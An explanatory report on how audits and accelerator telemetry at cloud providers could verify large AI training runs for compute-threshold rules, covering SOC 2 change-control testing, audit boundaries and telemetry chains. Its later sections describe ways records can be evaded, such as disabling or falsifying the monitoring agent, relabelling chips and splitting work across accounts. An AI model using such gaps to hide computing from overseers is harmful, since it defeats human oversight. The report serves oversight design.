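# Auditing Cloud Providers That Host AI Accelerator Clusters: What Monitoring and Change Records Can Verify

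## Why cloud providers matter for overseeing large training runs

A cloud provider is a company that owns or operates data centres and gives customers, or its own AI teams, access to the computing power inside them. A handful of these companies supply much of the computing power used for the largest AI models. Outside firms already audit them, mainly to show business customers whether a provider keeps data safe and services running. The same audits might also serve compute governance, the use of control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to oversee AI development. A government with rules for very large AI models may want to know who trained one, how much computing that took and whether the developer met its obligations. The provider's records are one of the few sources it could check besides the developer.

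### Chips, clusters and training runs

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that perform many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives the price of Nvidia's H100 at its 2022 release as $34,000 and the power draw of a single accelerator as about 1,000 watts, roughly that of a microwave oven. A node is a single computer containing one or more accelerators. A cluster is a set of nodes joined by a fast network to work on one job, and a data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

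A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and corrects the weights a little each time. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The computing needed to answer users' questions with the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with the training run, but answers to millions of users add up.

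Training at the frontier takes a great many chips. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second, close to the H100's speed, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them could do it in under twelve days at full speed, but would take longer in practice because no job keeps every chip busy all the time. Each chip handles a share of the data or a piece of the model, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves expensive hardware idle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that training a large system has for this reason required chips in one physical place. That requirement may loosen. Epoch AI expects that if training runs stop getting longer, developers could add chips, either by building bigger clusters faster or by spreading the work over more clusters.

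Few AI developers own such clusters. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware instead. The owner and user of a data centre can also be competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

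When a developer rents from a cloud provider, each company keeps its own records of the job, and an outsider can compare them. There is no second company to ask if the developer and the provider belong to the same corporation. Heim and colleagues still count in-house operators as providers, so that a technology company cannot avoid a rule by calling its usage internal.

### Why computing power is a convenient point of oversight

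Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, because few firms supply it and it can be detected, measured and withheld.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer uses a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or leaked model weights at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. Computing power is also quantifiable, unlike a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and network bandwidth. The inspector can use these figures to calculate the most computing a site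 could deliver in a month.

The supply of AI computing power is concentrated at almost every stage. Epoch AI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and that it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Epoch AI also calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator able to oversee those five would cover most of the hardware, but not all of it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

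Large AI data centers can be detected because of their size. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI makes such estimates from satellite images and building permits, without the owners' help. In September 2026, the sites tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Some facilities could also be underground or inside other industrial buildings, where they would be harder to detect.

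A more basic limit, which Sastry and colleagues concede, is that a satellite image of a data centre cannot show which model is training inside, or whether any is. Finding out would require the data centre's owner to monitor how customers use the machines and report it, which raises privacy concerns. Any plan to govern AI through computing power therefore soon has to involve the cloud provider.

### Compute thresholds

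Governments that want to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them need a measurable proxy for capability. Several have chosen the amount of computing used in training and set compute thresholds, which are amounts above which a rule applies. The two main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 of 2025, available in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets its threshold at 10^26, as did a US executive order of 2023 that is no longer in force. The hundred-thousand-chip cluster described above would take a little over a day at full speed to perform 10^25 operations.

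A compute threshold is appealing because it leaves most developers alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies are capable of frontier training runs, and that each makes one or two a year. But according to Epoch AI, training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology changes.

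Computing is also an imperfect proxy. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a developer can use less computing in training and more each time somebody uses the model, for example by generating many answers and choosing among them. In its illustration, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24. The paper concludes that thresholds remain a useful first screen but do not govern what happens after training. Even good evidence about training runs has the same limit.

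For anyone reading a provider's records, which computing the law counts matters as much as the legal threshold. Recital 111 of the EU Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts computing used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as the main run. California's law also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. The legal total for one model may therefore cover several jobs run months apart, perhaps on more than one provider's machines.

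Outsiders mostly have to guess at these totals. Epoch AI reviewed models released up to about mid-2025 and judged that 33 had passed 10^25 operations, but it could not rule out another 22. Where developers had disclosed too little, its researchers estimated the computation from test scores. When they tried this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated Claude 3 Opus this way, at 1.6×10^25 operations. If that estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 7×10^24, below the European threshold. Regulators can demand the developer's own figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing rule provides an independent technical way to verify that figure or confirm that the developer disclosed every relevant run.

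### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers fill this gap. They compare providers to banks, which must keep records, verify their customers' identities and act to stop illicit money flows. They set out four roles for providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting the premises, the machines and the network, for instance to stop a thief from copying the weights of a customer's model. The paper rates providers' present measures as probably sufficient against opportunistic attackers, provided customers do their part, and insufficient against expert attackers with money and patience. Record keeping means collecting and preserving information about customers and their usage. Providers already do much of this to bill customers and manage capacity. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use these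 records to trace the company that trained it.

Verifying requires more work, because the provider has to compare what a customer says with what the customer does. For example, a developer might state that it used its rented chips to train several small models, each below a threshold. The provider would then check whether the usage pattern fits that claim, and refer the case to a regulator if it does not. Enforcing means restricting access. A provider could withhold the chips for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

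The paper offers this as a conceptual model and does not settle which parts are ready for use. Providers already do the first two jobs for commercial reasons, so existing audits have something to examine there. Verifying and enforcing AI rules would be largely new work, with its own drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that commercially and strategically sensitive information about computing could attract spies once a regulator holds it. A developer could also evade a provider's checks by dividing its work among several providers, unless those providers report in a standard way and someone combines their reports.

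### What an overseer would need to know

To decide whether a developer kept a rule about large training runs, an overseer needs answers to five questions.

1. Who is the customer? The name on the account may be that of a subsidiary or a reseller, while the rule applies to the company that trains the model.
2. How much computing did the customer use? Thresholds count operations, whereas a bill counts hours and dollars, so somebody has to convert one into the other.
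3. Was it one training run? Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 went about half to research and training and half to inference, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A very large total can therefore contain no run above the threshold. A single run can also lie scattered across accounts that each look small.
4. Did the developer make the report that the rule required? Nothing in a chip's activity can settle this. The provider would need a copy of the filing, or the regulator would have to match filings against usage.
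5. Can an outsider trust the records? The provider writes them, earns money from the customer they describe and sometimes owns the AI team in question.

Heim and colleagues judged it feasible for providers to estimate how much computing a large job uses, and likely feasible to verify the identity of big customers and to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. They thought a provider could not learn finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking directly at the customer's code or data. These judgments are based on the tools providers had in 2024, and they assume that the provider wants to find the answer.

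Checking whether records can be trusted is traditionally an auditor's job. In a third-party audit, the provider hires an independent firm to examine whether the safeguards it describes exist and work. The provider supplies records and makes staff available, and the auditor tests part of what it receives and issues a written opinion in one of several standard forms. Often no law requires an audit. US rules on arms-related data, for example, involve no formal certification for cloud providers, but Heim and colleagues note that many providers still choose to be audited by a firm certified under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services.

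Government inspectors act under legal power rather than a contract. They decide when to come and what to see, and refusing them can bring a penalty. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, neither the US executive order nor the proposed EU Act had a practical system of randomised inspections. Evaluators who test an AI model give it questions or tasks to find out, for example, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The AGORA text of California's law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Testing a model can uncover a dangerous ability but may not reveal how much computing power was used to train it. An auditor can also find a provider's locks and logs in good order without asking what its customers train.

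## How an audit of an AI cloud provider is carried out

In an audit, a "control" is a safeguard that the provider applies routinely, such as requiring a second engineer to approve every change to live systems. A large provider makes too many changes to review them all, so the auditor tests the control on a sample of them. The audit follows a fairly fixed order, from choosing the criteria to giving the opinion.

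### Choosing the criteria

Cloud companies that serve American businesses usually choose SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a kind of audit report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) devised. Its criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A provider decides which categories its report will cover and writes its own controls to meet their criteria, so two providers can satisfy the same criterion in different ways.

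CC7 and CC8.1 are the criteria most relevant to monitoring and change records. Their wording appears in *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, a published audit report on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CC7 requires a company to detect configuration changes that open new vulnerabilities, monitor its systems for anomalies, determine which anomalies are security incidents, and respond to and recover from those incidents. CC8.1 requires it to authorise, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures.

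The anomalies in CC7 are those that threaten the provider's own objectives, such as an intrusion or an equipment failure. A customer's training run above a compute threshold would not normally count as one if the customer pays and the machines run smoothly. But a provider's objectives under SOC 2 can include obeying the laws that govern its services. If a law required providers to identify large training runs, auditors could probably test the relevant controls under the existing criteria.

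ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it assesses its risks, chooses safeguards and reviews them regularly, and a certification body checks that this management system works. The resulting certificate states its scope but gives outsiders much less detail than a SOC 2 report. FedRAMP, the US federal programme, is more prescriptive. A provider writes its own controls for SOC 2, whereas FedRAMP sets a minimum list based on how much harm a breach could do. FedRAMP assessors have traditionally worked from SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's long catalogue of security controls.

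The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), which deals specifically with AI systems. Its *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) covers 243 controls and has separate guidance for five kinds of organisation, including model developers and cloud providers. On 22 June 2026, the Alliance published an updated set of audit steps for cloud providers, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).

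These guidelines are advice and have no legal force. Each entry states a control in a sentence or two and then lists steps for the auditor, often along with older ones from the association's general Cloud Controls Matrix. The level of detail varies a lot. The entry on configuration baselines has a single new step, while the entry on isolating customers' AI workloads has four long stages covering interviews, records, inspection and evaluation. The association expects auditors to use professional judgement to adapt the steps, so two auditors could follow the guidelines and still do quite different amounts of work.

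Several entries name GPUs and TPUs. Auditors check that customers who share accelerators cannot reach each other's data (AIS-13) and that the provider clears chip memory before the next customer arrives (AIS-14). They also review plans for keeping accelerators available during an outage (BCR-03 and BCR-04), how the provider handles driver and hardware changes (CCC-02 to CCC-04), and alerts for departures from the approved state (CCC-07). These entries mainly concern protecting the chips and the data on them and keeping the chips running.

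### Boundary, description and assertion

The provider next draws the system boundary, which defines the services, sites, staff and software that the audit covers. It writes a description of the system inside the boundary and lists the system's controls. Its managers also sign an assertion, a formal statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria. In METR's case, the organisation under audit was responsible for making the description complete and accurate, selecting the criteria and identifying the risks.

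The auditor judges whether the description fairly presents the system it names, but the provider chooses that system. An auditor can therefore carry out the audit correctly without examining the cluster an overseer cares about.

### Interviews and lists of records

Fieldwork begins with interviews of the people who operate the controls. For CCC-02, the AICM entry on testing and approving changes, the auditor asks the heads of infrastructure engineering how the company qualifies new hardware, updates accelerator drivers and firmware (the low-level software stored in a device), rolls out changes in stages and reverses those that go wrong. The auditor learns how the process is meant to work and which systems hold the records. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, because an engineer may describe the official procedure when the team uses a quicker one.

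The auditor then needs the population, which is the full set of records that could be tested. For a change control, this might be every infrastructure change in a year. For AIS-13, the population is an inventory of equipment that includes GPU and TPU clusters, the network between them, and the schedulers (the programs that assign jobs to chips).

A provider could leave something off such a list by mistake or on purpose, so the auditor checks it against other sources. Under AIS-13, these include procurement records, data centre capacity documents and databases of the resources the provider has allocated. A forgotten cluster might turn up as a purchase with no matching inventory entry. Of all the steps in an ordinary audit, this one comes closest to what a compute regulator needs, because the regulator can't add up a customer's computing correctly if machines are missing from the list. The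 auditor uses the inventory more narrowly, to choose which equipment to test for isolation between customers.

Auditors need to check computer-generated lists separately. When they examine under CCC-04 who can change accelerator settings, they read the script that produced the access list, since a faulty filter could omit accounts without warning. They also compare the list with login records and customer subscriptions.

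### Proving that the list of changes is complete

Most large companies track changes with tickets, electronic forms that record what someone wants to change and who approved it. In CCC-02, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors start with evidence of what actually happened to the machines, even though asking for all the tickets is the easiest way to get a list of changes to sample from. This evidence can come from sources such as deployment logs, which systems write automatically when software or settings go live. The auditor takes a sample of those deployments and checks whether each one has a matching ticket in the ticketing system.

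Suppose a provider made 1,000 infrastructure changes in a year and filed tickets for 970 of them. Engineers made the other 30 directly on live machines without telling anyone. If the auditor samples from the tickets, every ticket may match a deployment that was properly tested and approved, and the auditor would conclude that the control worked perfectly. Even checking all 970 tickets would miss the 30 undocumented changes. If the auditor samples from the deployment logs instead, the sample is drawn from all 1,000 changes, and any of the 30 it includes will show up as a deployment without a ticket.

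Tracing tickets to the work they describe can reveal a ticket for work that nobody did, or a deployment that differs from what the manager approved, but it cannot establish that every change has a ticket.

The forward test depends on the logs, and an engineer who signs in to a server and changes a setting by hand may leave no trace in the deployment system. It helps that CCC-02 draws on many other sources, including hardware inventories, records of driver and firmware updates, cluster management logs and network configuration files. A change missing from one may appear in another. The provider runs all of these sources, so although the guidelines call them independent, they are independent only of the ticketing system.

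The guidelines also slightly overstate what the test shows by describing the traced sample as "ensuring" that the population includes all deployments. If every deployment in a sample has a ticket, the population is unlikely to be missing many deployments, but it could easily be missing a few.

The same reasoning would apply to a register of large training runs, if a law required providers to keep one. An inspector who picked runs from the register and confirmed that each took place would learn nothing about runs the provider had left out. To find those, the inspector would have to start from scheduler logs or chip allocations, pick out the biggest jobs and look for each one in the register.

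### Sampling and testing

Once the population of changes looks complete, the auditor selects which ones to test. CCC-02 calls for a balanced sample that includes new hardware platforms, accelerator driver updates, network upgrades and changes to the scheduling software, but it doesn't specify a sample size. For each change, the auditor looks for evidence that staff tested it, introduced it gradually and could have reversed it, and that the right people approved it. For example, the security team must approve a change to security settings, and the procurement team must approve new hardware.

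The 2025 public report from OVHcloud, the American subsidiary of a French cloud group, gives an example of what an auditor finds in a change ticket. The ticket records who asked for the change, its type and details, any evidence of testing, and approval by a change advisory board that meets every week. The company also requires an impact analysis and a plan for undoing the change. Changes that staff classify as "Urgent" go through a shorter approval process. An auditor can compare the approval time in the ticket with the deployment time in the log, and any change deployed before it was approved needs an explanation.

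An auditor can test some controls directly. Under CCC-04, the auditor verifies that a customer cannot reach another customer's resources and that an unauthorised account cannot exceed its quota, the cap on how many accelerators it may use. Quotas exist to ration scarce chips, but an overseer could also use them to estimate the most computing an account could have used. If an account's quota never exceeded 1,000 GPUs during a month, and an auditor has confirmed that the cap works, the account cannot have used more computing than 1,000 GPUs running all month would provide, though a customer with several accounts could have used more in total.

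The auditor records a result for each control. DigitalOcean's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes four possible results:

- The control worked in every case tested.
- The auditor found a test deviation, meaning that the control did not work as described.
- The provider changed how it applied the control during the period.
- Nothing happened that would have triggered the control, so there was nothing to test.

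Readers can easily misread the last result. If a provider had a procedure for reporting very large training runs but no customer started one that year, the audit would contain no evidence about whether the procedure works.

### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually six or twelve months. CAS Assurance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) explains that a control is suitably designed if it would achieve its purpose when people use it as intended, and operates effectively if people have consistently used it that way. For the two-engineer approval rule, a Type 1 auditor would confirm that the rule exists, that the company has put it into practice and that it would prevent unapproved changes. A Type 2 auditor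 would also examine a sample of changes from the whole period.

Anyone asking about a past training run needs a Type 2 report, because a run lasts weeks or months and the controls must have worked throughout. The report must also cover the dates of the run. AWS's web page *SOC* describes two SOC 2 cycles a year, each covering the previous twelve months, with one ending on 30 September and the other on 31 March. The reports follow about two months later, so the first report to cover a run from October to December would appear in late May.

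Providers cover the period since their last audit report with bridge letters, in which managers summarise any important changes to their controls. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page describes these letters as attestations by the provider's own management, and no auditor has tested their contents.

A new service has no operating history to test, so its first report may be a Type 1. In January 2026, Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which it keeps physically separate from its other regions. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* reports that the cloud's first attestations were Type 1 and covered 69 services. New AI clusters can come into use quickly, and a large training run could finish on one before any auditor has tested a full period of its operation.

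### The opinion and reasonable assurance

The auditor ends with an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria "in all material respects". A few deviations found in testing do not necessarily change the opinion. If the problems are serious, the auditor can qualify the opinion by naming an area where the controls fell short, or issue an adverse opinion on the whole. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

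An audit offers reasonable assurance, a high but unquantified level of confidence that stops short of certainty. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance about the controls, and the controls in turn give reasonable assurance that the provider keeps its commitments. IBM's managers acknowledge in a public report on their cloud that people can make mistakes or get around controls, so the result is "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance". An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion even if an individual change broke the rules or nobody logged an individual job.

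### What a reader sees in METR's report

Companies usually show their SOC 2 reports only to customers and business partners, often under a confidentiality agreement, but METR's is available in full. METR has about 30 staff and rents its computers from AWS, so its report is far shorter than a cloud provider's would be, though it follows the standard format.

The report opens with a letter dated 16 December 2025 from the auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida. The auditor concluded that, as of 1 August 2025, METR's controls were suitably designed to meet its commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively on that date and that AWS applied the controls METR's design relies on. The letter limits the report's use to METR, its partners and a few other groups, including regulators who understand the criteria and the limits of such audits.

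The managers' one-page assertion follows. The description is longer and covers the platform METR uses to test AI models, including its software, staff, data and procedures. Developers' test environments are outside the boundary. According to the description, no one can approve their own change, and every approved change leaves a permanent entry in the log of the version control system, which stores each revision of the code. An auditor could use such a log for the forward test described above.

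The last part lists METR's controls under each criterion. Under CC7.2, which covers anomalies, it lists an intrusion detection system, a log management tool and a monitoring tool that sends an alert when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. The report does not give the thresholds or show whether anyone responded to an alert. Under CC8.1, METR requires staff to authorise, document, test, review and approve changes before they go live. Its development procedures also cover emergency changes.

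Because this is a Type 1 report, the list of controls contains no tests or results. A Type 2 report would normally add how the auditor tested each control and the result. Those entries would be the most useful part for someone trying to verify a training run, because they would show whether the auditor had examined the accelerator clusters or only other systems that follow the same rules.

### What exclusions leave out

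An audit opinion applies only inside the boundary, and providers commonly leave out subcontractors, customers' own activities and some of their sites.

Auditors can leave a subcontractor's controls out of an examination and list what the subcontractor is expected to do. METR's auditor did this with AWS, which is responsible for guarding the data centres and destroying old equipment. METR's managers read AWS's SOC 2 report once a year to check on those controls. A reader who wants assurance about the whole system needs both METR's report and AWS's, which may cover different dates.

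The excluded company can also be the provider's parent. OVH Group develops software for OVHcloud, its US subsidiary, and until December 2025 hosted some of the subsidiary's systems in Canada. The subsidiary's auditor examined neither service. The report lists developing and installing patches for the control panel, which customers use to manage their servers, as the parent's responsibility under CC8.1, the change management criterion. The subsidiary received a favourable opinion that covered change management, but nobody tested the parent's control panel patches for the audit.

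Excluding what customers manage and run matters even more for AI oversight. IBM's report on its Virtual Private Cloud, for May to October 2025, covers the underlying servers, system software and network devices, but excludes customer-managed virtual servers and customers' workloads and data. This is sensible for a security audit, because IBM does not control what its customers run. However, it means that the auditor's opinion does not cover whether a customer carried out a large training run.

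IBM also excludes "key reports" that the cloud services produce, so a regulator could not use this audit to confirm that a usage report from one of those services is accurate. The SOC 2 reports from AWS, IBM, OVHcloud and METR all leave out the processing integrity category. That category covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which makes it the natural one for a count of chip-hours or operations.

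Whole regions can also lie outside the audit boundary. OVHcloud's report covers the system of its US subsidiary, which has data centres in Virginia and Oregon, while the parent group runs 44 data centres worldwide. Oracle's *System and Organization Controls (SOC 3) Report* (2024) lists its sites by name and includes the one in Riyadh only from 31 July 2024, although the audit period began on 1 April. A training run there in June 2024 would have fallen outside the audit, even though the provider, the country and the year all appear in the report.

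### Which providers' audits cover accelerators

Most large AI cloud providers have SOC 2 reports, but it is often hard to tell from public documents whether those reports cover their accelerators. SOC 3 reports are public summaries of SOC 2 reports that include the auditor's opinion but leave out the individual tests.

DigitalOcean is the most explicit about which products its audit report covers. In March 2025 it announced that its Type 2 report now included GPU Droplets, its virtual machines with Nvidia H100s. It also publishes a SOC 3 summary. Epoch AI does not name DigitalOcean among the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.

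CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing, states that its Type 2 report covers its bare-metal servers, which give a customer a whole physical machine, and its service for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Customers can rent CoreWeave's GPU nodes in either way, so the audit includes the accelerators. CoreWeave does not specify in that statement which of its 40 or more data centres the auditor covered, and customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to request the reports, according to its *Trust Center*. Two other specialists in AI computing, Crusoe and Lambda, also have Type 2 reports. Lambda emails its report on request, according to its *We Pull Our Socks (SOC) Up For Security*.

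For the largest providers, the public information is mostly a list of services. Google Cloud (2026) includes Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, and Google Kubernetes Engine in the scope of its SOC reports. The list, last updated in July 2026, has no separate row for Cloud TPU, and it is unclear from the list whether another service covers TPUs. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) gives a total of 188 services for the year to March 2026. AWS names the covered regions in its public SOC 3 report. It adds new regions at the next suitable audit cycle, so a recently opened one may not be covered yet. Oracle's 2024 report lists "Compute" among its services without distinguishing accelerators from ordinary servers.

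To settle this, an overseer would need the system description in the full SOC 2 report and a list of the clusters the provider regards as part of each service. But these lists describe products that providers sell. When a company trains models on its own hardware, no outside customer asks for a report on that cluster. For instance, Google's list of cloud services does not show whether an auditor has examined the machines Google DeepMind uses to train its models.

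## What accelerator telemetry records and whether it can be trusted

Even an audit that covers the right cluster mostly tests the provider's controls and reveals little about individual jobs. To find out what the chips were doing in a given month, an overseer needs telemetry, the measurements that hardware and software report automatically. Providers collect it to find faults and keep expensive machines busy. Each reading passes through several programs between the chip and the archive, and at most of these steps someone with the right access can change or delete it.

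### From the chip to the archive

Each measurement comes from a sensor or counter on the accelerator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide as standard. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Software can collect all nine once a second without measurably slowing the job, and none contains a customer's code, data or model weights.

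GPUs also have more detailed performance counters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's counters can track arithmetic operations, instructions and memory accesses. Engineers usually use these counters to debug and speed up programs, though they also seem to be what a compute threshold calls for. The machine's administrator controls who can read them, as Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains.

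Nvidia's *Telemetry and Observability*, a reference design for AI data centres, shows a typical route from the chip to the archive:

1. A collecting agent, a small program on every node, gathers the readings into batches, adds identifying details and sends them on.
2. A central gateway filters the readings, keeps a sample of some, converts them to a common format and routes them to one or more stores.
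3. A buffer holds the data when a large cluster produces more than the stores can absorb at once.
4. A short-term store keeps readings for one to two weeks, for live monitoring and alerts. A cheaper long-term archive keeps data for months to years.

Operators filter telemetry because there is so much of it. If each GPU in a 100,000-GPU cluster reported nine readings a second, the cluster would produce about 78 billion readings a day. To save money, an operator can keep one reading a minute, or only hourly averages, and still run the cluster well.

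A Type 2 audit can cover a year, and by the time the auditor arrives, the short-term store has discarded almost all the data from that period. The auditor therefore depends on the archive, which holds only what the gateway let through. Nvidia's "months to years" describes common practice, so a provider that deleted archived data after three months would still be following the design.

Nvidia is stricter with the companies that supply machines for its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. Its *Telemetry Requirements* (2026) obliges them to send Nvidia metrics and logs, preferably within 120 seconds. The network data must cover connections to customers and the outside world, connections between GPUs, management traffic, the switches that link GPUs inside the newest systems, and each machine's network cards. Nvidia also lists nine types of log, including records of all traffic entering and leaving,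 several kinds of switch log, and the event log of each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the server remotely.

The two-minute delivery rule incidentally helps oversight because once Nvidia has a copy of the data, the supplier can't alter its own records without creating a mismatch between the two sets. But the supplier can still alter a reading before sending it. Nvidia receives the data as a customer and has no duty to show it to a regulator, and the published requirements set no retention period.

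Telemetry from Google's TPUs passes through a similar chain. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPU VMs* describes an agent called the AI Telemetry Collector, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine. One part queries the TPU's software for the chip's utilization and memory use. Another reads the hardware directly, whether or not a job is running. The agent then labels each reading with the customer's project, virtual machine and location. According to Chatterjee and Nasiri's *Stop Training Blind*, the readings normally end up in Monarch, Google's global monitoring database.

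Google also publishes counts of active and allocated chips, labelled with the customer's reservation, and records each project's use of its TPU quota. Its health records also identify the physical machine and the cluster. An overseer could use those labels to match a virtual machine to a physical machine in the inventory.

### What each signal reveals

Heim and colleagues made an early inventory of this data in 2024 from conversations with providers and their privacy policies. They found that providers already collected billing data, power use and network traffic, and that some also collected chip-level readings such as memory bandwidth. Providers did not normally keep or inspect customers' code and data. Chip-level readings have since become easier to get. Nvidia's reference design collects them on every node, and Google's standard TPU images include an agent that collects them.

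The 2024 inventory assessed whether a customer could falsify each item. An overseer also has to consider whether the provider could, so the table below covers both.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who can alter it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allocation and billing hours | Which account held which chips, and for how long | The provider. Customers can hardly change it, but can spread work over several accounts | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
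| Chip use | How much of the time a chip was working, or how close it came to its top speed | The provider, and any customer who controls the machine's software | The purpose of the work. A chip can be "busy" all day and still perform few operations |
| Memory bandwidth | How heavily a chip was reading and writing its own memory | The same people as for chip use | What the data was, and how many operations the chip performed on it |
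| Power | How much energy a chip, machine or building used | For chip readings, the same people as for chip use. For a building's meter, whoever controls the meter | How much computing each unit of energy bought, which varies with the type of arithmetic |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines were probably working on the same job | The provider, through the switches. A customer can rearrange a job to change the pattern, usually at some cost in speed | The content of the traffic, and exchanges between chips inside one machine if only the outer network is logged |
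| Traffic leaving the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere may have taken part | The provider. A customer can delay, compress or reroute transfers | The content, if encrypted, and anything carried out on a disk |

Google's TPU readings include duty cycle, which is the percentage of time the chip was processing something, and TensorCore utilisation, which compares the number of operations the chip's matrix-multiplication unit performed with the number it could have performed. A badly written job could keep the duty cycle near 100% while TensorCore utilisation stayed low, so anyone converting these readings into a count of operations needs to know which one the provider kept.

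Billing hours are the hardest of the six signals for a customer to fake and the least informative about the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated billing records and power metering as deployable in April 2026, but noted that each provider's billing data covers only usage of its own service and omits privately owned machines.

### Where the chain breaks

The weakest point is often the customer's own machine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only the programs it runs, while the provider controls the operating system. That is true of many virtual machines, but customers who rent whole machines, such as CoreWeave's bare-metal servers, usually install the operating system and GPU drivers themselves. They can remove the monitoring agent or make it report false figures. TPU customers can do this without renting a whole machine, because Google's agent runs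 in the part of the system they control. Chatterjee and Nasiri give the one-line command that stops it, and a customer who replaces the agent's settings can stop sending telemetry to Google while keeping a private copy.

The provider still has other sources of telemetry. It owns the network switches and the power supply, and it can often read temperature, power and some performance data through the baseboard management controller, which runs independently of the customer's operating system.

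A gap in the data can also have an innocent cause. In *gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user with a cluster of A100 GPUs could not run a performance analysis tool. The likely cause was that Nvidia's monitoring software was already using the same counters, which only one program can use at a time. The advice was to turn the monitoring off temporarily. Thousands of engineers presumably do the same, so an hour of missing data on a few machines is very weak evidence of wrongdoing, though a month of missing data on a thousand machines would be much stronger.

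Sampling causes a different kind of gap. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* samples TensorCore utilisation for 10 microseconds in every second, or 0.001% of the time. A training run that lasts weeks still produces millions of samples per chip, so random errors largely cancel out. Missing machines are a worse problem, because averaging can't recover data from chips that never reported.

Labels are easier to overlook. Telemetry is evidence about a customer only because a program has attached a project name or machine number to it. If a provider relabels 1,000 accelerators as "internal testing" for 30 days, the customer that used them has 720,000 chip-hours removed from its total. Every reading is still correct, and the total for the data centre does not change.

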